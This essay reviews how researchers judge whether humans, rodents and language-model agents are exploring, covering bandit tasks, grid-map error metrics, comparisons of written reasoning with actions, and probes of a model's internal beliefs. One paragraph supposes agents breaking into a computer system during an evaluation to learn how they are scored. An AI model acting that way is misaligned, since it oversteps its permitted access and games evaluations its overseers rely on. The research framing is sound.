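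We can learn more about the player's motives by changing the task and seeing how much she watches. If she watches more when she has a hundred turns than when she has ten, she is probably watching to improve her later bets. If she watches on the very last turn, that cannot be her reason, so she must like seeing the lights or have lost count. The experimenter supplies the two buttons, but whether she is exploring depends on whether she uses them according to what there is to learn.

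We can make the opposite mistake with an ordinary bandit by concluding that the player has only one motive because each pull yields both reward and information. The horizon task leaves the two outcomes mixed and changes only what the information is worth. We learn more about the player from its result because she isn't given a separate act for each motive, but the task doesn't show whether any single choice was exploration or exploitation.

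### Exploring without a trade-off

The sampling paradigm also separates information from reward in time, because people try options for free before making one real choice. But each sample shows a sum of money, so people can already start to favour the option they will later choose. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026) avoided this by using colours instead of sums of money.

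Participants chose repeatedly between two options, each of which produced shades between blue and orange. A mostly blue option gave blue shades about two-thirds of the time and orange shades otherwise, and a mostly orange option did the reverse. Both options could be of the same kind, so learning which kind one was did not reveal the other. The analysis covered 27 people in a first group and 27 in a second group used to check the results.

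In the *match* condition, participants earned a reward whenever they drew a target colour, as in an ordinary bandit task. In the *guess* condition, they drew freely for 8, 12, 16 or 20 turns, without knowing how many they would get, and then had to say which colour one of the options mostly gave. The draws themselves earned nothing.

Someone who wanted to be ready for that question should always draw from the option she is less sure about. Alméras and colleagues designed the shades so that their sum gives the evidence for blue or orange, and the option whose sum is closest to zero is the uncertain one. From about the seventh draw, people chose the uncertain option more often in the guess condition than in the match condition, but between the second and fifth draws they did the opposite. They tended to draw several times from one option and then switch to the other, which is not part of the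 optimal strategy.

People repeated their previous choice about equally often in the two conditions, so an observer who only counted switches could not have told people who were collecting rewards from people who were only learning. But they repeated choices at different times. In the guess condition they mostly stayed with options that were still new to them, while in the match condition they gradually settled on a favourite.

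Alméras and colleagues explain the early runs by competing pressures to learn enough about the current option before leaving it and to sample whichever option is most uncertain. A person who draws a second time from the same option reduces her uncertainty about it but neglects the other, so whether she is exploring well depends on whether we consider one option or both. The runs may also just be easier on memory, since she has to track only one total at a time. In a third condition, people had to find an option of a given colour and name it at the end. The early runs were weaker there, although the reward was still delayed.

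The guess condition removes the conflict between learning and earning on each draw, but participants still earned money for correct answers. An ideal planner who cared only about that money would also sample. The experiment therefore shows how people gather information when they give up no reward to do so, but not whether they want information for its own sake.

### Curiosity and caution

In most of these experiments, researchers assume that the unknown attracts people or leaves them indifferent. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, propose that it also repels them. Learning about an unfamiliar option may uncover new rewards, but the option may be dangerous.

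The analysis covered 62 people, who had each made about 500 choices among six arms. The three blue arms could win or lose 1 Swiss franc, or do neither, and the three red arms could win or lose 2 francs. Without warning, all the arms of one colour would change together, so that arms that had been winning on average started to lose, and losing arms started to win. On each turn, the probability of this was 1/16 for blue and 1/4 for red.

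Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in this task. *Estimation uncertainty*, *e*, is high when a person has little evidence about an arm. *Unexpected uncertainty*, *u*, is the probability that the arms of a colour have just changed. In their model, a person who has just played a red arm scores the three red arms as follows, where *Q* is the value estimate:

- the arm she has just played: *Q* − *e* − *u*
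- each of the other two: *Q* − *e* + *u*

Suppose a red arm with an estimate of 0.5 and an *e* of 0.1 suddenly loses, and she now thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the red arms have changed. The losing arm's score falls to −0.2. Another red arm has a lower estimate, 0.3, and a higher *e*, 0.2, because she knows less about it. Its score is 0.7, so she will probably try it next. If *u* were zero, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.1, and she would probably stay with the first arm.

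A model with only the *u* terms fitted better than a model with only the penalty for *e* for 95 per cent of the participants. The combined model fitted better still for 82 per cent. Each model had one adjustable number per person, so extra flexibility does not explain the combined model's better fit. The combined model also earned the most money when Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts simulated the task 500 times. In the simulations, avoiding poorly known arms earned more than seeking them out.

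Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call the motive behind *u* curiosity, but a simpler motive might produce the same choices. When the red arms change, the losing ones become winning ones. A person who had worked this out would make the greedy choice after a surprising loss on a red arm, which is to switch to the red arms she had been avoiding because she now expects them to win. The model responds to a change only by giving less weight to old results, so it cannot represent her reasoning, and a bonus for *u* would fit her choices well. Participants knew that the arms would change without warning, and some may have noticed how they changed. Applying the horizon test just after a change would help separate the two motives, since only a person who expected a win would still switch.

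People's attitude to uncertainty also seems to depend on the task. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites evidence that people sometimes seek uncertainty and sometimes avoid it. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the same people three bandit tasks. On average, participants sought the less familiar option in two of the tasks but avoided it in the third, where the payoffs of all four options kept drifting.

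### Choosing the worse option out of boredom

Some choices depart from the best-looking option without teaching the chooser anything. In a *probability-learning* task, a person repeatedly predicts which of two lights will come on. If red comes on at random 75 per cent of the time, she does best by always predicting red, which makes her right on 75 per cent of turns. Many people predict red on only about three-quarters of turns, which makes them right about 62.5 per cent of the time.

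Every prediction of blue is non-greedy once she knows that red is more common, so it meets the first part of the textbook definition of exploration. But whatever she predicts, she sees which light comes on, so predicting blue gives her no information she would not get by predicting red.

One explanation is that always giving the same answer is boring. Suppose a correct prediction is worth *r* to her and variety is worth *b* × *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of turns on which she predicts blue. The best share for her is then

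*q* = 1/2 − *r*/(4*b*)

If *r* and *b* are equal, she should predict blue on a quarter of turns, as many people do. If the experimenter raised *r* by half, she should predict blue on an eighth of turns, and if he doubled it, never. Her choices would be a sensible compromise between winning and relieving boredom, although an observer who counted only correct predictions would call them mistakes.

Higher pay would also make a careless person concentrate, so confirming this prediction would not be enough to show that she is bored. Or she may be looking for a pattern and predict blue whenever she thinks it is due. If the experimenter rolled a die in front of her to decide each light, she would have no reason to look for patterns, but the task would be just as dull.

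If she pulled B at the two slot machines only out of the same boredom, she would still see what B paid, and an observer might well record the pull as random exploration. Boredom is less likely to explain the results of the horizon task, because students made the same four forced pulls before the first free pull in both short and long games.

### Is there a tendency to explore?

These experiments concern what people do on average. Researchers also use such tasks to compare individuals, and often assume that someone who explores a lot in one task is exploratory in general. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, tested this assumption on 678 people, using seven measures from five behavioural tasks and four from questionnaires with statements such as "I actively seek as much information as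 I can in new situations".

If the measures captured one tendency, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. But most of the behavioural measures correlated with one another and with the questionnaires at less than 0.2, the low threshold that Anvari and colleagues had set. The statistical model that best fit all the scores treated behaviour as specific to each task. Within a task, however, people were fairly consistent. Among the 254 who returned after a month, how often they switched arms in the bandit task correlated at 0.51 with their switching in the first session.

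Earlier, smaller studies had contradicted each other. Anvari and colleagues point out that one, with 56 people, found a correlation of −0.33 between exploration in the sampling paradigm and in an observe-or-bet task. Their own pilot with 38 people found +0.44 for the same two tasks. Both results were statistically significant, so a reader who saw only one of the studies could have got even the direction of the relationship wrong.

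Witte and colleagues used computer models, instead of counting switches, to estimate how much each person explored. They tested 236 people on three bandit tasks and retested 175 of them after six weeks. Reliability is how well a person's scores from the two sessions agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For directed exploration, it was only 0.30 in the horizon task and about 0.51 in the other two. The correlations for directed exploration between pairs of tasks were 0.39, 0.17 and 0.12.

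Two unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation we could expect is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the horizon task and either of the others, that is about 0.39, so the observed correlations of 0.17 and 0.12 are low even after allowing for unreliability. For the other two tasks, the maximum is about 0.51 and the observed correlation is 0.39, about three-quarters of it. On average, people avoided uncertainty in one of these two tasks and sought it in the other, but those who avoided it least in the first tended to seek it most in the second.

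This suggests that the weak agreement between tasks is partly a measurement problem. When Witte and colleagues simplified their models, they found a common factor for directed exploration across the three tasks, and another for how closely people followed the value estimates. Both factors were strongly related to working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, but not to how exploratory people said they were. A high score for directed exploration may therefore reflect someone's ability to keep track of what she doesn't know more than her desire to find it out.

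Neither study rules out an exploratory trait, but watching a person play one bandit task is not enough to call her an exploratory person. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that she tends to explore in that task and will probably do so again next month.

### Exploration or escape in animals

Animals cannot report their motives, so researchers often measure their exploration by how much they move. In the *open-field test*, a researcher puts a rat or mouse into a bare, walled arena for a few minutes and records how far it travels, how often it rears up and how much time it spends away from the walls. An animal that travels far may be learning about the arena, or it may be frightened and trying to get out.

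The distance an animal travels cannot distinguish these motives, because the researcher put it in the arena and gave it nowhere else to go. A decline in movement over several sessions doesn't help much either, because the animal may have learned all there is to know about the arena or just that there is no exit.

A better test would connect the arena to the mouse's home box and leave the door open. A mouse that only wanted to escape should go home and stay there, while one that wanted to investigate should come out again. The researcher could also put a new object in the arena, which would give the curious mouse more to investigate but give the escaping mouse no reason to return. If a mouse travelled far in the closed arena but never left its box when it had a choice, the distance it covered would be poor evidence of curiosity.

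Even then, a mouse may be exploring and trying to escape at the same time. On Gozli and Dolcini's account, a mouse that runs along the walls looking for a gap is exploring, much like a person who is lost, because it is acting to learn about its options. A mouse that bolts blindly from one corner to another is also trying to escape, but need not be exploring. To tell the two mice apart, a researcher could open a small gap in the wall and later return the animals to the same arena. A mouse that had been searching should have learned where the gap was and should head straight for it.

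Choice experiments with rodents have a related difficulty. In many of them, an option stops giving rewards and the animal has to switch to another. A rat that switches may be seeking information about the new option or only abandoning the old one. Some researchers have therefore adapted the horizon task for rats, which run to different places for their rewards. A rat has to learn from training or a cue how many choices are left, whereas people can read this on a screen. A rat that ignores the horizon may therefore not have understood it.

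## Judging whether language-model agents are exploring

In a language-model agent, a program describes the situation to the model in words, the model writes its next action, and the program carries out the action and reports the result. An experimenter can tell the model how many choices it has left, which is harder with a rat. The evidence about the agent's motives also differs from that for bandit programs or rats. Unlike a bandit program, a language model usually has no value estimates that an outside observer can read, and the companies that run the largest models rarely let outsiders examine their workings. But many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often includes a plan to explore.

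An observer can therefore study what the agent does, what it writes and, if the model's files are public, what happens inside it.

### Scoring moves on a hidden map

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, judged agents by their actions alone. Each agent moved around a grid map that it could not see. At every step it learned its position, which directions were open and whether its cell contained a task. Some tasks could be completed only after others. To win, the agent had to complete a final goal within a limit of three times as many steps as the map had cells. When the agent found a task, it learned the names of the tasks directly before and after that one, but not where they were. The names were random codes such as D7UX, so the model could not guess the order from general knowledge.

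A task is *pending* if the agent has found it and could now complete it by going back. Park and colleagues sort every step into one of four cases:

| Case | Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No task is pending | Explore, by heading for an unvisited cell |
| 2 | The final goal is pending | Exploit, by going to the goal |
| 3 | Other tasks are pending and no unvisited cells remain | Exploit, by going to a pending task |
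| 4 | Other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a suitable cell nor brings the agent closer to one. It counts as an exploration error when the agent should be exploring, an exploitation error when it should be exploiting, and both when it could do either.

Park and colleagues accept either kind of move in the last case because they do not want to penalise differences in strategy. In one of their examples, an agent can return to a pending task in five steps through cells it has already visited, or in seven steps that include five unvisited cells. The better route depends on what is in the unvisited cells, which the agent doesn't know.

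Distance alone would miss an agent that keeps going back and forth. Suppose it stands in the middle of a corridor, with unvisited cells beyond both ends. It steps up, back, down and back again, and every step brings it closer to one end or the other. Park and colleagues therefore also count how often the agent has looped, or used the same cell or passage more than twice, since it last made progress. The fourth step is an error by this rule, because it takes the agent to the middle cell for the third time.

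The two error rates overlap because some errors count towards both. Suppose an agent makes 4 errors in 40 steps when it should explore, 1 in 20 when it should exploit, and 8 in 40 when it could do either. Its exploration error is 12 out of 80 and its exploitation error is 9 out of 60, so both are 15 per cent. The 8 errors counted twice make up two-thirds of the errors in the first rate and eight-ninths of those in the second. A high exploitation error may therefore be very weak evidence of how well the agent exploits.

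### What the scores show

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often. A straight line fitted to success against the logarithm of exploration error accounts for nearly all the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error accounts for almost none of it (R² = 0.006).

Park and colleagues point out that this fits the structure of the task, because an agent cannot complete tasks it has not found. Success may also affect the error rate, since an agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a lost agent can keep making errors until it runs out of steps. The result is good evidence that these agents failed mostly by not finding things, but it does not show that exploring matters more than exploiting in other tasks.

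Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time. They explored about the same amount in the first half of a run, but Gemini explored more after that. In one example, where two routes towards the goal were equally long, Claude kept to cells it had already visited, while Gemini went through new ones.

If the goal is ready to complete, nothing the agent finds on the way can help it, so Gemini's route looks like the choice of the novelty-lover at the two machines. But the two routes were the same length, and Gemini may just have had a habit of breaking ties that way. A researcher could test this by making the unfamiliar route one step longer. An agent that still took it would be accepting an extra step to see new cells.

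A low exploration error does not show that an agent is trying to learn, either. On a map of narrow corridors without loops, a program that always keeps a wall on its right enters each dead end once, backs out and goes on to the next. It makes no errors as long as no task is pending, although it keeps no map or record of which cells are new.

The metric would probably detect this program once the goal was ready, because the program would continue its tour, often moving away from the goal, and so make exploitation errors. This part of the metric works a little like the horizon test, because information has lost its value by then and the agent should stop looking for it. An agent that does well both before and after that point goes some way towards meeting the standard of response. But so would a program with the fixed rule "go to the nearest pending task, or to the nearest unvisited cell if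 there is none". That program raises the same difficulty as the player who follows a correct chart.

A high exploration error does not show that an agent lacks interest in exploring. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of the cells it had visited, the cells it could reach but had not visited, and the tasks it could now complete. The model could have worked all of this out from earlier messages. With the summary, its success rate rose from 63 to 93 per cent and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, so its main problem seems to have been keeping track of where it had been.

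A single sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration also raised its success rate from 63 to 80 per cent. When an agent explores because of such a sentence, an observer may attribute the aim of exploring to whoever wrote the prompt, much as we might attribute the purpose of epsilon-greedy's random step to the programmer.

The results also depend on what a model already knows. In a separate test, Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with the steps of cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate stayed at 25 per cent, but its exploration errors became more common and its exploitation errors much rarer. To judge what information is worth to an agent, an observer has to know what the agent can already guess, which is hard to establish when the task uses ordinary words.

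### Other ways to score behaviour

Karim and Keon (2026) found in *Explore or Confirm?* that reminders help in a different task. Their agents had to find a good candidate using a fixed number of noisy, simulated laboratory measurements. Three of the five models used most of their measurements to retest the same candidates. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting and, on real protein data, led two of the models to pick much better candidates.

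Karim and Keon call a first test "exploring" and a repeat test "confirming". But a repeat test also yields information, and it can stop an agent from choosing a candidate that did well the first time only by luck. If we judge by outcome, as some researchers do with the free samples in the sampling paradigm, both kinds of test are exploration. On that view, the three models explored a great deal but concentrated too much on a few candidates.

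*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides the reward an agent misses into what it never discovered and what it discovered but failed to collect. But an agent that found a reward by accident would get the same credit as one that went looking for it.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) puts agents in an environment with no task or instructions and measures the share of checkpoints they reach. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to complete tasks reduced its average share from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts' network, by contrast, learned to explore when trained for reward, so the effect depends on what the training tasks require. One advantage of the measure is that agents have no assigned reward to collect instead of exploring. However, it can't distinguish an agent that wants to know what is there from one that wanders.

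### When a model writes that it is exploring

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models wrote about exploring with what they then chose. It covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets, with problems such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. In one problem, the model looks for the best of 1,728 ways to run a reaction, which differ in the base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that attaches to the catalyst). In each of ten rounds, the model picks five combinations to test and sees the results.

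Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and rated the intention to explore from 0 to 1. Akke and colleagues compared these ratings with three measures of how exploratory the choices were:

- *Novelty* is the share of components in which a chosen combination differs from the most similar one the model has already tested.
- *Rarity* is high if the components of a combination have seldom appeared in earlier tests.
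- *Coverage gain* is the increase in the share of all available components that the model has tried at least once.

A combination that changes only the ligand has a novelty of one in five, or 0.2. The reaction has 26 possible components, so a round whose only new components are two ligands has a coverage gain of about 0.08. Akke and colleagues compared each score with what random choices would have achieved, and allowed for exploring being easier in early rounds.

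The rated intention did not correlate with novelty or rarity, and had only a weak positive correlation with coverage gain. The models stayed close to combinations they had already tested. They also tended to choose combinations whose results a separate statistical model could predict with some confidence, even more than a purely greedy statistical method did.

Yet 92 per cent of the reasoning samples mentioned exploration, and the models usually did what they wrote. They chose about 70 to 85 per cent of the components they had written about exploring, compared with about 10 to 20 per cent of those they had written about avoiding. A model could carry out its written plan and still explore very little, for example by trying an unfamiliar ligand as planned while copying the other four components from a test that had gone well.

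Akke and colleagues conclude that the models "sincerely intend to explore" but are bad at finding informative combinations. Further tests give this some support. When the models could use a statistical tool that accounted for uncertainty, their rated intention correlated positively with all three measures. The correlation became stronger when Akke and colleagues also removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool. If the models had written about exploring purely out of habit, we would not expect their use of the tool to vary with what they wrote.

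GPT-5.4 is a partial exception. The best ligand in the reaction problem is the little-known CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target" and then did not use it. CgMe-PPh made up only 5.6 per cent of the model's choices, but 48.5 per cent when Akke and colleagues reworded the problem to remove all references to chemistry. The same change reduced the share of X-Phos, a much better-known ligand, from 63.3 to 12.3 per cent. What GPT-5.4 had learned about X-Phos in training seems to have influenced its choices more than its own descriptions of CgMe-PPh as worth exploring.

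### A model as judge

These results depend on GPT-5-mini's ratings of the reasoning. Akke and colleagues compared those ratings with two other models' on 447 samples, all from GPT-5.4 working on one dataset, and found correlations of 0.84 and 0.71. Random errors in the ratings would weaken any correlation between intention and behaviour, but by less than a fifth at this level of agreement, so they do not explain a correlation of zero.

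A bigger worry is that all the judges could make the same error. The prompts included instructions to "maximize discovery potential" and to describe the strategy used, so a model might write about exploring because of those instructions. Three judges could then wrongly agree that the text expressed an intention to explore.

The horizon test would help here and would be easy to run, because the prompts already state how many rounds are left. A researcher could show a model the same results twice, saying once that more rounds remain and once that this is the last. A model that explores to improve its later results should write less about exploring in the last round and also choose differently. If it writes just as much about exploring in both versions, we should give less weight to what it writes.

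Investigators could face the same problem after a security incident. Suppose some agents broke into a computer system during an evaluation, and their written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation scored them. That would be a desire to learn, though perhaps only as a means to a higher score. The investigators would still have to decide how far to trust what the agents wrote.

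Newer models have replaced most of those that Park and Akke and their colleagues tested. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer their makers' leading models. OpenAI has introduced a new flagship (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), Anthropic has launched a new Claude model (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026), and Google has announced a new Gemini (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5 and GLM-4.7 also have successors. The newer models may well make fewer exploration errors, or match their words to their choices better.

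### Looking inside the model

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, on a nine-by-nine grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The set-up follows *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that an agent chose the best move less often as grids grew larger and had more obstacles.

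The model saw the whole grid at every step, so it had nothing to explore. The experiment is still useful because Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs and values separately. An observer needs some idea of both to say that an agent is acting in order to learn.

They estimated beliefs with *probes*, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned, the probes were always right about whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations that were not in their training data. They identified its exact position 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy fell to about 89 per cent for the key and the door and 13 per cent for the position.

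Okcu and colleagues used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate values. They looked for a value for each situation such that the model's moves tended to lead to situations with higher values. These values predicted 45 per cent of new moves made after reasoning, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four possible moves.

With both estimates, they could calculate how far an action fell short of the best one given the model's beliefs. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to being in one cell and 20 per cent to being in another. Moving left is worth 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, and these values are reversed for moving right. Left has an expected value of 0.8 and right has 0.2, so a model that moves right has a *belief-action gap* of 0.6. Information identifying the cell would be worth 0.2, because the model could then always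 get 1 instead of the 0.8 expected from moving left.

The belief-action gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first, so reasoning seems to have made its actions more consistent with its beliefs. The estimated value of knowing its exact situation rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

That second quantity is a value of information, the quantity an observer of exploration would most like to measure. On a partly hidden map, a researcher could check whether an agent went to look more often when the figure was high. But on this grid the figure is hard to interpret that way, because the model could see where it was. The figure may have risen only because the model's position was harder to decode with the probes after the model had reasoned.

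### Do the written reasons affect the action?

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the model's written reasoning influenced its moves by interrupting the reasoning and adding a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its original choice, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had been at least 95 per cent sure. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. So, at least for this model, the written reasoning affects the decision as well as describing it.

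But some of the reasoning came too late to affect the choice. When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose at different points in its reasoning, they found that its preference typically settled about halfway through, and almost always before the model stated its choice in words. A judge like GPT-5-mini, which reads the reasoning as a whole, may therefore base its rating partly on sentences that had no effect on the choice.

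In three cases the model also moved towards a wall, although it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, but the model may not have used that information when it chose its move. Okcu and colleagues similarly note that the probes show that information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. They also warn that the values they inferred may not be the model's true values, and they use words such as "belief" and "preference" only as labels for what they measured.

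The standard of internal cause requires more than this. A researcher could run a public model on a map like Park and colleagues', look for an internal estimate of what the unvisited cells might contain, then lower that estimate directly and see whether the agent stopped visiting those cells. Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that this would be difficult. They could read from the model's activity how settled its next move was, but when they edited that activity to produce a particular move, they succeeded only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than with a random edit of the same size. Replacing the activity over the last dozen or so words of reasoning with activity from another decision worked better, but only in about a fifth of cases.
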